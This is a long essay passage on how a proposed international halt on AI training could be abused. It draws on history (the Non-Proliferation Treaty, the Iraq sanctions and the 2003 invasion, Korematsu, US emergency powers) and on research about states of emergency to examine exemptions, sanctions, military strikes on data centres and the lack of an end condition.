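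The MIRI draft is fairer than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because it forbids large training runs to everyone, including the founders, while the treaty exempts five countries from its ban on nuclear weapons. But the draft lets people keep using the models they already have, and most of the strongest belong to American and Chinese companies. Under the training limits, no company in Brazil or Japan could legally train a model as strong. If the halt lasted thirty years, these countries would have to rent their best AI for that whole time from the two countries whose governments ran the halt, unless they could manage with models whose weights anyone can download. The date the agreement took effect would then matter to AI companies much as 1 January 1967 matters to countries under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes as nuclear powers only those that had exploded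 a nuclear device before that date.

Rivalry between the founders would give other countries some protection. The United States would have little reason to help China bully Vietnam, for example. But requiring both founders to agree mainly protects countries from new restrictions, and does much less for anyone who needs an approval. A Vietnamese company asking to train a model would need approval from both inspectors, so either government could hold up the project and demand concessions. The founders could also trade favours at other countries' expense. China might allow an exemption for an American ally in return for an exemption for one of its own allies. The two governments already swapped chip licences for magnets in 2025. A council with more members, like the fifteen-seat version, would make such bargains harder.

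### Whether numerical limits would leave less discretion

Defenders of a halt can fairly reply to Patel that their main rules are numerical limits. An inspector who counts the operations in a training run doesn't need to decide what "autonomy risk" means. Training a model to criticise tariffs takes no more computation than training one to praise them, so a government couldn't use a limit of 10^24 operations to block only the critical model. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was about how the military could use an existing model, which a limit on training doesn't regulate. If the MIRI draft contained only its upper and lower limits, and nobody could change them or grant exceptions, it would leave officials far less room for abuse than a law about national security does.

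Between the two limits, however, the draft relies on the judgement of inspectors and the technical body. Training runs in this range would cost roughly $10,000 to $1 million, so most applicants would be universities and small companies, which are the least able to hire lawyers or wait for an appeal.

Officials can also change a numerical limit. American export rules for AI chips have set numerical limits since 2022, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within them. In April 2025 the government sent Nvidia a letter imposing a new licence requirement on the H20, without having to show that the chip broke the published limits. Nvidia warned investors that the change could cost it $5.5 billion. The MIRI draft's director-general could do something similar with the emergency power to change the training limits, and could nearly always cite steady progress in algorithms as a respectable reason for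 lowering them.

A change like this is usually a poor way to put pressure on one company, because it affects everyone over the new limit. It works better when very few companies are close to the limit. The H20 requirement affected Nvidia far more than anyone else, and a small cut in the upper training limit could stop one company's nearly finished run without affecting its competitors.

Exemptions are easier to direct at a particular country, and the nuclear treaty shows how a government can bargain with one. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls, and in 1992 they agreed not to supply countries that kept any of their nuclear sites closed to inspectors. The United States later offered to get India an exemption from this rule. In January 2006, while Congress was considering the plan, the American ambassador in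 Delhi, David Mulford, warned publicly that the effect in Congress would be "devastating" if India did not vote against Iran at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The US government said this was his personal view. India voted against Iran the following month, insisting that it had decided on the merits, and the exporting countries granted the exemption in 2008.

The MIRI draft's exemptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles would probably do a lot of good, and a halt without them would be harder to defend. They would also be very valuable to countries with large car or drug industries, such as Germany, Japan and Switzerland. None of the three would have a seat on the original council, and either founding government could veto exemptions for them.

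## Sanctions and military force

A government that defied the authority could face penalties ranging from a formal complaint to air strikes. Mistakes do more harm here than with the authority's other powers, because a bombing can't be reversed the way a refused permit can. Sanctions against a government also fall mostly on people who never chose its policy, and leaders may have to order a strike before they know whether the accusation is true.

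### What the drafts allow

Under the MIRI draft, a state that suspects another of cheating first notifies the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can investigate and impose the penalties in Article XI. Under Article XII, states are expected to try trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council before they use force, except in an emergency.

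Article XII requires "credible evidence" that someone "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI". The target can be a company or a country that never joined, and the response can go as far as "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". Attackers must minimise harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". They must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ended.

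Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". A training run isn't an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but far fewer accept a right to destroy something that might become dangerous later. One could argue that members consented to such strikes by joining, but that argument doesn't cover non-members.

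The draft also changes what happens to the attacker. Members promise not to treat a measured strike as a provocation and to "not undertake reprisals or sanctions" over it. A state that bombed a foreign data centre today would risk a response from the target's allies. Under the draft, it would mainly face a review by the council, where the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. The United States and the Soviet Union quarrelled in 1946 over whether to allow vetoes on punishment. In the treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a majority of the fifteen council members could condemn a strike by any state, and the council would have to report every strike to the full membership. But that treaty would also leave states open to attack after they lawfully withdraw.

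### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also threaten each other's AI projects without an international authority. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers are already close to this situation, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

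If the United States began a crash programme to build superintelligence, China would have a strong reason to sabotage it. If the Americans lost control of the superintelligence, everyone would be in danger, and if they kept control, China might be at their mercy. If the Americans expected sabotage, they might never begin the programme.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of steps a state could take to stop an AI project. It would start by spying on developers' messages and devices, then secretly corrupt training runs or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack data centres or their power plants, first by hacking and then with missiles. The last step is an attack on many data centres, or threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary. To keep a conflict small, they want states to agree on what the steps are,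 build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

This arrangement avoids some risks of abuse because it has no central body to capture and needs no worldwide register of small clusters or police force to watch researchers. But the attacker alone decides whether an attack is justified. A state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", and the rival doesn't have to explain its decision to anyone. Secret sabotage is particularly easy to misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps hackers avoid detection. A government could ruin a foreign company's harmless commercial model, and the company might blame its own engineers. Fear of retaliation would restrain the United States and China from doing this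 to each other, but it would do little to protect a company in Brazil.

It is also unclear whether the standoff would last. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it, though governments could improve both abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms would probably make it temporary, though it accepts that an open race also raises the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades, and propose it as a way to gain time and bargain for better verification.

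### Iraq under sanctions

The UN imposed its most severe sanctions ever on Iraq. On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq, with exceptions for medicine and, in some circumstances, food. After the Gulf War, the Council kept the ban and said it would lift it once Iraq showed that it had given up its forbidden weapons. Iraq had been buying most of its food abroad with oil money. Its economy collapsed, but Saddam Hussein remained in power throughout.

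In 1995 two researchers who had helped survey Baghdad for the UN's food agency wrote in *The Lancet* that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. One of them later withdrew the figure after checking some of the interviews, but it had already become famous. In May 1996 a television interviewer asked Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, about half a million dead children. Albright answered that the price was "worth it", a reply she later regretted.

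A larger survey, which the Iraqi government helped carry out, seemed to confirm the story. In 1999 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, reported that the death rate among children under five in central and southern Iraq had risen from 56 to 131 per 1,000 births. This implied about half a million extra deaths between 1991 and 1998.

In *BMJ Global Health* in 2017, Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli of the London School of Economics compared these results with several surveys conducted after Hussein's fall. They found that the later surveys, which covered the same years, showed no major rise in child deaths under sanctions, and concluded that Hussein's government had manipulated the 1999 data. Their finding is convincing because the later surveys agree with each other, but it doesn't mean the sanctions were harmless. Ordinary Iraqis lost their savings, and schools and hospitals decayed for more than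 a decade. A government under sanctions has a reason to exaggerate such harm, and the body imposing them has a reason to play it down, so an AI authority would need someone independent to measure it.

The UN tried to protect civilians through the oil-for-food programme. From December 1996, Iraq could sell oil and spend part of the money, which the UN held, on food, medicine and other essentials. But Iraq could choose the buyers and suppliers. An inquiry led by former US Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker reported in 2005 that Hussein's government had used this power to collect about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks, involving more than 2,200 companies. The government made about $11 billion more by smuggling oil outside the programme, some of it with the knowledge of Security Council members. The inquiry also found that Benon Sevan, the UN official in charge, had corruptly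 received nearly $150,000, which Sevan denied.

If an AI authority cut a country off from chips but made an exception for hospitals, somebody would have to choose which hospitals and suppliers qualified. If the sanctioned government chose, it could sell the permissions or give them to its friends.

### Estimates of deaths from sanctions

Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot looked beyond Iraq in a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Global Health*, comparing death rates by age group in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. They used several statistical methods to separate the effect of sanctions from other differences between countries, and checked whether deaths rose after the sanctions began. They estimated that unilateral sanctions, which governments impose without the UN, were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year (95 percent confidence interval roughly 368,000 to 761,000).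 Armed conflict is linked to a similar number of deaths each year.

Governments usually impose sanctions on countries that are already in trouble, so some of these people might have died anyway. The methods behind the estimate reduce that problem but can't remove it. Weisbrot co-directs a Washington think tank that has long criticised American sanctions, although that doesn't make the estimate wrong.

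The study found no statistical evidence that UN sanctions raised death rates. This may be because the UN has mostly avoided complete trade bans since its sanctions on Iraq, in favor of arms embargoes and measures against named people. There are also fewer UN cases to study, so a real effect would be harder to detect.

An international authority's sanctions could still be harmful. The MIRI council could only call for sanctions, which national governments would impose, and Article XII lets a state start its own, so in that respect they would resemble unilateral sanctions. They could also be harder to escape. A country under American sanctions today can often trade with China instead, but a country cut off by both founders would have few alternatives. If the founders withheld only AI chips and the machines that make them, the harm would probably be much smaller.

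### The Kadi case

Sanctions on named people spare the rest of the population, but officials can pick the wrong person. On 17 October 2001, a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with al-Qaeda. The European Union froze his assets two days later. Nobody had given him a hearing or shown him the evidence, and the UN had no independent official he could appeal to.

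Kadi sued in the European courts. In 2005 a lower court held that it had almost no power to question a Security Council decision. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice overruled it and annulled the freeze, because Kadi had been unable to defend himself. The court gave the EU three months to correct the fault. The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and froze his assets again. The lower court annulled the new freeze in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that decision in July 2013.

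The Security Council responded to this kind of criticism in December 2009 by creating an ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests to leave the list. At first the ombudsperson could only report to the committee. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless every committee member votes to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012 following an ombudsperson's review, eleven years after listing him. People on most other UN sanctions lists still can't use the ombudsperson.

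Visa bans and asset freezes would be an obvious way to punish researchers who worked on a forbidden AI project or investors who funded it. Article XI of the MIRI draft lets states, but not individuals, complain about misuse of the agreement, so a researcher whose own government had requested the sanctions would have nobody to complain on their behalf. Kadi won his court challenge to an asset freeze because European judges were willing to defy the Security Council, and many states that joined the agreement would have no such courts.

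### The 2003 invasion of Iraq

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. His description of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons relied heavily on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not interviewed. The defector admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story.

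UN inspectors were in Iraq at the time. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors looking for chemical and biological weapons, said the remaining work would take months. The United States and Britain failed to win support for a new resolution authorising force and went ahead without one. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

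The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country. Its final report, published in October 2004 under Charles Duelfer, the former deputy head of UNSCOM, found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons. In 1991 Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed most of its chemical weapons. Soldiers did find several thousand chemical munitions that Iraq had made before 1991. The report also concluded that Hussein wanted to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, so the sanctions and inspections seem to have worked better than people realised at the time. Iraq Body Count, which compiles reports of deaths, has recorded more than 180,000 violent civilian deaths since the invasion.

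It is hard to say how far the weapons were a pretext. Intelligence agencies in countries that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq was hiding something. But Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons as the main reason for war because everyone in the government could agree on it. Officials can sincerely fear a weapon and also want to remove a regime, and wanting to remove the regime makes them less likely to question weak evidence of the weapon. Article XII forbids pretexts, but a government with mixed motives could honestly deny using one.

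Iraq had contributed to the mistake by destroying many weapons secretly in 1991 and keeping poor records, so it couldn't prove they were gone. Article V of the MIRI draft is meant to prevent this by requiring oversight when a state destroys chips and giving the state a certificate of their destruction. An honest state could use the certificates to defend itself, though they wouldn't help against a rumour about chips it had never owned.

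### Why most alarms could be false

Even a fairly good test produces many false alarms when most suspects are innocent. Suppose that intelligence agencies suspect 1,000 sites, that 50 of them are breaking the rules, and that a test flags 90 percent of the violators and clears 90 percent of the innocent sites. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The test would flag 45 violators and 95 innocent sites.

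| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Innocent sites | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All sites | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged sites, about a third, are real violations. A government that bombed every flagged site would hit 95 where there was no violation, and would still miss five real violations.

More evidence helps a great deal if it is independent. If the agencies ran a second, equally good test on the flagged sites, about 81 percent of those that failed both would be real violations. After a third test, the figure would be about 97 percent. But each test would also wrongly clear some guilty sites, for a total of about 14 of the 50 after all three. Someone who thinks a single missed site could end humanity might find that unacceptable and prefer to strike after the first test.

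Independent evidence is hard to get. Several Western governments believed that Iraq had mobile laboratories, but much of their information came from the same defector. An AI authority could make a similar mistake if the American and Chinese agencies both relied on one informer, or on the same faulty estimate of a building's electricity use.

Inspecting the site is probably the best second test. Under the MIRI draft, a single state can begin an attack without a vote, but a challenge inspection requires the agreement of the whole council. If China blocked an inspection of its ally's data centre, the United States could argue that it had no peaceful way left to check and that force was the last resort. The fifteen-seat version requires only a majority for an inspection, which makes this scenario less likely.

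### Attacks on data centres

Attacks on Amazon data centres in 2026 give some idea of what happens when a military targets such sites. On 1 March, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon designs its regions to survive the loss of one zone, but the attack disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain*. Payment companies, a taxi and delivery service, and several large banks reported disruptions. Amazon said the damage also impaired services that government bodies relied on, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). In September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two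 of the sites, according to Mint's *Decoded*.

In October Ukraine struck three of the six data centres of Yandex, Russia's main internet company, in response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian ones, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). The struck sites held three supercomputers with Nvidia chips, so they had some value for AI. They also supported ordinary life, and courts in at least eight regions or districts lost online hearings and recordings, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupted Russian court operations* (2026). Yandex later restored about 97 percent of the affected cloud customers' data, but the rest is permanently lost, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026).

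Neither campaign was meant to stop dangerous AI. An attack with that aim might be more careful, but the attacker may not know what a data centre is being used for. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes it as highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the Amazon sites. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers, and they can move work from one building to another. Hospitals use cloud services too, and one that loses its patient records may have to turn people away even if it is hundreds of kilometres from the attack.

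The MIRI draft would reduce this danger at declared sites, because members would try to keep AI chips apart from other computers. The separation is meant to make inspection easier, but a strike on the chips would also do less damage to everything else. Separation would help less if hospitals and banks depended on the AI models running there. It might not help at all at a secret site, which is the most likely target, because a state hiding AI chips might well put them among ordinary servers.

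The laws of war also require attackers to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain. If the danger is human extinction, that test could permit almost any attack. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths, so a government could cite that risk to justify a strike that killed hundreds. The main remaining limit would be the requirement that force be necessary, and the attacker would be the first to judge whether it was.

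### The argument for credible force

Defenders of these powers reply that a believable threat rarely has to be carried out. Scher and colleagues describe deterrence as central to their agreement. They put it in writing so that every government knows what to expect, and to set conditions on force that states might use anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues are blunter: "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". The case of North Korea supports this argument to some extent. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and years of sanctions have not made it disarm. A state secretly building superintelligence might need to succeed only once, so the authority might not have years to respond.

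Military strikes on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Iraq responded with a much larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. The strikes on Iran in 2025 damaged its enrichment plants but left inspectors unable to find its uranium. All of these strikes hit countries without nuclear weapons. Nobody has bombed North Korea's programme, largely because North Korea could devastate Seoul in return.

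Deterrence also depends on obedient states being safe. In the illustration above, an honest site has a 10 percent chance of failing the first test, and a guilty site has a 90 percent chance. That difference gives a government a good reason to obey if a failed test leads to an inspection, but if a failure leads straight to an air strike, even an honest government has a reason to hide its chips.

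## Emergency powers in wartime and what became of them

Governments would justify a halt as an emergency response, and would presumably promise to give up the extra powers once people could build superintelligence safely. Governments at war have made similar promises and kept some of them.

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows in a war or a depression and then shrinks, but not to its earlier size. He called this the ratchet effect. By the usual measures, the US government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, according to the Independent Institute, where Higgs was a senior fellow. Federal spending followed this pattern in the First World War, rising from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919 and never falling below about $2.9 billion in the 1920s. After inflation, that was still about two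 and a half times the 1916 level, though much of the difference was spent on war debts and veterans.

The main criticism of Higgs is that government would have grown anyway. The economist Tyler Cowen (quoted in Econlib, 2014) points out that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. He adds that many Western governments were already growing before 1914. This is a strong objection to Higgs's explanation of public spending. It matters less for a halt to AI development, where the worry is about particular powers, such as searching a laboratory or seizing chips, because a country can have a large welfare state without those powers.

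### The incarceration of Japanese Americans

On 19 February 1942, about ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066. It let military commanders designate areas and exclude "any or all persons" from them. The order named no ethnic group, but the Army used it to remove people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. The government held about 120,000 people in camps without charging them with any crime. Roughly two-thirds of them were American citizens.

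Fred Korematsu, a welder born in Oakland, California, refused to leave, and police arrested him that May. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction six to three in December 1944. The majority accepted the Army's claim that there had been no time to separate the loyal from the disloyal.

Government officials had reason to doubt that claim. General John DeWitt, who ordered the removal, first wrote in his official report that time was not the problem, because nobody could tell loyal and disloyal Japanese Americans apart however long they took. War Department officials rewrote the passage and burned copies of the first version. The report also claimed that people on the coast had been signalling to enemy ships, although the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had investigated and found no evidence of it. Two Justice Department lawyers drafted a footnote to warn the Court about the conflict.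 The War Department objected, and the Court received a much vaguer footnote.

Researchers found the lawyers' memos and a surviving copy of the first report in the early 1980s. In November 1983 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal court in San Francisco, threw out Korematsu's conviction. Earlier that year a commission set up by Congress had concluded that the causes of the internment were "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". In 1988 Congress apologised and granted $20,000 to each survivor. About 82,000 people received the money.

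Korematsu shows why judges tend to defer when officials claim urgent danger. The officials have the evidence, much of it secret, and judges fear that people will die if they wrongly overrule the military. Justice Robert Jackson warned in his dissent that the Supreme Court had approved a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need. In 2018 the Court declared that the decision had been wrong from the start. In the same ruling it upheld President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, largely because it deferred to him on national security.

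A judge deciding whether to stop a raid on a suspected AI laboratory would be under even more pressure. The government's lawyers could say that a mistake might end humanity, and the evidence might consist of foreign intelligence and restricted research that the laboratory's lawyers could not see.

The incarceration ended with the war. In December 1944, the Army announced that most people could go home. The next day, the Court ruled in another case that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it accepted was loyal. The last camp closed in March 1946, but the law under which the government had prosecuted Korematsu remained in force for another thirty years.

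### The Trading with the Enemy Act

Another wartime law, the Trading with the Enemy Act, lasted longer and was used for things much further from its original purpose. Congress passed it in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. The act banned trade with Germany and its allies and let the president regulate foreign exchange and gold exports.

On 6 March 1933, two days after taking office, Roosevelt used the act to close every bank in the country, because panicking depositors were withdrawing their money. The United States was at peace, and it was doubtful that the act allowed this. Three days later, after about 40 minutes of debate in the House, Congress passed a bill that approved the closure and extended the 1917 power to any national emergency that a president declared.

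The banks began to reopen within a few days, but the president kept the new power. In April 1933 Roosevelt used it to make Americans hand over most of their gold, and they could not freely own gold bars again until the end of 1974. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson used it to limit American investment abroad. He relied on an emergency that President Harry Truman had declared over the Korean War, although the fighting had ended more than fourteen years earlier.

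The bank closure was probably a good use of emergency power, since it stopped the panic. Most of the later uses had some economic purpose too. Congress had given presidents a power useful in many situations, and each new use became a precedent for the next.

### Emergencies that nobody ended

In January 1973 a Senate committee began studying how to end Truman's emergency. It found that three others were also still in force, though senators had believed Truman's was the only one. The oldest was Roosevelt's banking emergency, then almost forty years old. President Richard Nixon had declared the other two, over a postal strike in 1970 and over trade and currency in 1971.

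Nobody had a complete list of the powers that these declarations made available. Staff of the U.S. Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies searched the Air Force's computerised copy of the federal code for words such as "invasion" and "national defense", then checked several thousand results by hand. They found 470 laws, according to the committee's *National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers* (1976). Together the laws let a president seize property, control transport and communications, and restrict travel. One was the law used against Korematsu. The committee noted that most living Americans had spent their whole lives under emergency rule.

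Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. It repealed the law used against Korematsu and, from September 1978, ended most of the powers that presidents still held under the old declarations. It also made new emergencies expire after a year unless the president renewed them. Under 50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651, each house of Congress must meet at least every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency.

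The National Emergencies Act of 1976 made emergency powers easier to track, because presidents now have to declare emergencies publicly and name the laws they are using. It has been much less effective at ending emergencies. Presidents renew them routinely, and neither house of Congress voted on ending one until 2019. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that this kind of veto was unconstitutional. Congress now usually needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. More than 40 emergencies were in force by 2025, most of them the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments or individuals. The oldest dated from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

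### The 2025 tariffs

The 1976 reform exempted the main economic power in the Trading with the Enemy Act. In 1977 Congress limited that power to wartime, except for uses already under way, and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for peacetime emergencies. The new act applies only to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Presidents used it for almost half a century to freeze assets and restrict trade.

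In February 2025 President Trump used the 1977 act to announce tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, declaring emergencies that mostly concerned illegal drugs. In April he declared the trade deficit an emergency and announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from nearly every trading partner. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) reports that no president had used the act for tariffs before.

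Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but let them continue during the appeal. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act does not authorise tariffs. By then the government had collected more than $130 billion, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Within hours the administration imposed replacement tariffs under a 1974 trade law. The ruling still reduced the president's freedom, because that law limits such tariffs to 15 percent, and to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

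The Court ruled that the power Congress gave presidents to "regulate" imports did not include taxing them, so it did not have to decide whether the trade deficit was really an emergency. The act has eight other verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and none of them lets a president raise money. Judges can interpret a statute without access to secret evidence, so they are more willing to overrule a president on this kind of question than on whether a threat exists. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Court struck down Truman's seizure of steel mills because no law allowed it.

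The wording of a halt would therefore matter a great deal in court. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the authority modify its own definition of "dangerous AI activities", so a company would struggle to argue that the authority had exceeded that definition.

### What the statistics show

Individual cases can mislead, because historians remember the worst abuses. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if 4 democracies in 100 would otherwise have eroded in a given year, about 7 in 100 would do so under an emergency.

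The emergencies may not have caused the decline. Governments often declare them when a country is already in trouble, and a leader who plans to weaken democracy may declare one as a first step. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), an earlier version of the study, compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. That version's estimate was 59 percent for the same number of countries and the same years, so the exact figure seems to depend on choices in the analysis.

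The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a better comparison, because the same threat reached nearly every country at about the same time. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, scored countries' constitutions on how easily a government can declare an emergency and on the powers it gains by doing so, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights or censoring the media. They compared up to 158 countries day by day. Governments that stood to gain more power were significantly more likely to declare an emergency, whether they were democracies or not. How easily they could declare one made no clear difference.

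Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments with more recorded infections were more likely to declare an emergency, so their results don't support their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. The evidence on abuse is mixed. They counted 132 actions against journalists, such as arrests and new restrictions on reporting, and governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to take them than governments that hadn't. But 52 percent of autocracies whose constitutions grant large emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16 percent of autocracies whose constitutions grant few.

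In an earlier study of natural disasters in up to 122 countries, the same two economists found that more people died where the constitution gave the government more emergency powers, even after allowing for how many people each disaster had affected. Leaders may have used the powers for their own benefit instead of organising relief, but that would not easily explain why the link was no stronger where the government had actually declared an emergency. Another possible explanation is that countries with sweeping powers in their constitutions also have weaker building codes or less competent officials.

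Governments also break the rules on emergencies fairly often. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali) classifies 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, about one in seven, and finds that autocracies were more likely to make them. During the pandemic, however, *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) finds that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk. Democratic governments therefore do not reliably obey the law when they are frightened, and fear of superintelligence could affect them in the same way.

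Removing emergency rules from constitutions probably wouldn't help. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that countries without such rules declare emergencies more often than countries with them. The studies give more support to limiting what a government gains from an emergency, although none of them covered an international authority.

### Controls that ended

Governments have dismantled some very large wartime controls, often quickly. In the First World War, the US War Industries Board decided which factories got scarce materials. It closed on 1 January 1919, seven weeks after the armistice. Its successor in the Second World War, the War Production Board, stopped civilian car production during the war and closed in November 1945. Petrol rationing in the United States ended the day after Truman announced Japan's surrender.

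Britain took longer to end its wartime controls. Food rationing continued until 1954 because food and foreign currency were still scarce, and the government even rationed bread from 1946 to 1948, which it had not done during the war. Wartime identity cards also remained. In December 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his to the police. The courts upheld his conviction, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for routinely demanding a card that Parliament had introduced for wartime security. The government abolished the cards in February 1952.

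| Measure | Began | Ended | Main reason it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| US War Industries Board | 1917 | 1919 | Armistice |
| US petrol rationing | 1942 | 1945 | Japan's surrender |
| British identity cards | 1939 | 1952 | Public resistance and criticism from judges |
| British food rationing | 1940 | 1954 | Food supplies recovered |
| US banking emergency | 1933 | 1978 (most powers) | Act of Congress after a Senate inquiry |
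| New York City rent control | 1943 | Still in force for some flats | |

The controls that ended soonest annoyed a lot of people every day. Drivers wanted petrol, manufacturers wanted to sell cars again, and many of the officials were businessmen on loan who wanted to return to their companies. Everyone also knew when the war was over. The powers that lasted had no effect that most people would notice. Few Americans knew that the banking emergency still existed in 1970, and hardly any knew about SHAMROCK, the secret reading of telegrams that also began in wartime. Later officials found these powers useful and had no reason to draw attention to them.

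A halt would probably contain both kinds of power. AI companies and their investors would lose a lot from the ban on large training runs and would campaign to end it. The chip register and the monitoring of researchers would bother far fewer people, and intelligence agencies would find them useful for other work. Governments might therefore lift the training ban and keep the monitoring, unless the agreement gave each power its own expiry date.

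### Who would decide that the danger had passed

No surrender or armistice would mark the end of a halt. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and suggest what that might require:

- a strong field of alignment research, with a record of solving problems over several years
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
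- strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI
- a single AI project that the whole world could monitor and that would proceed cautiously.

Governments might also want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and international instability first. Scher and colleagues leave the details open and put these conditions in their explanation of the plan, not in the articles that would bind governments. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration.

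The Executive Council would judge whether the halt should end. Because the council acts by consensus, either founding government could keep the halt going alone. Every member state could attend a review conference every three years, but the conference could not change anything itself. The articles on revision and duration do not require the council to consult independent scientists. Scher and colleagues cite a public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for "strong public buy-in" as well as scientific consensus before anyone builds superintelligence. The draft also provides no way to measure public buy-in.

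Consensus among experts could take a very long time. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 percent or more, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Evidence might not settle the disagreement among researchers, because the hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems more capable than the halt would permit. Researchers could spend twenty years making existing models safe, and a cautious official could still reasonably say that nobody knew whether the methods would work on superintelligence.

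A numerical test would be easier for outsiders to check, but it might not end the halt any sooner. New York's rent rules continue as long as the city declares a housing emergency, which it may do while the rental vacancy rate is 5 percent or less. The city's 2023 survey found a rate of 1.4 percent, and the council renewed the emergency the next year. Many economists think rent control discourages building and so helps keep homes scarce. A halt could similarly last longer because it prevents experiments that might show it is no longer needed.

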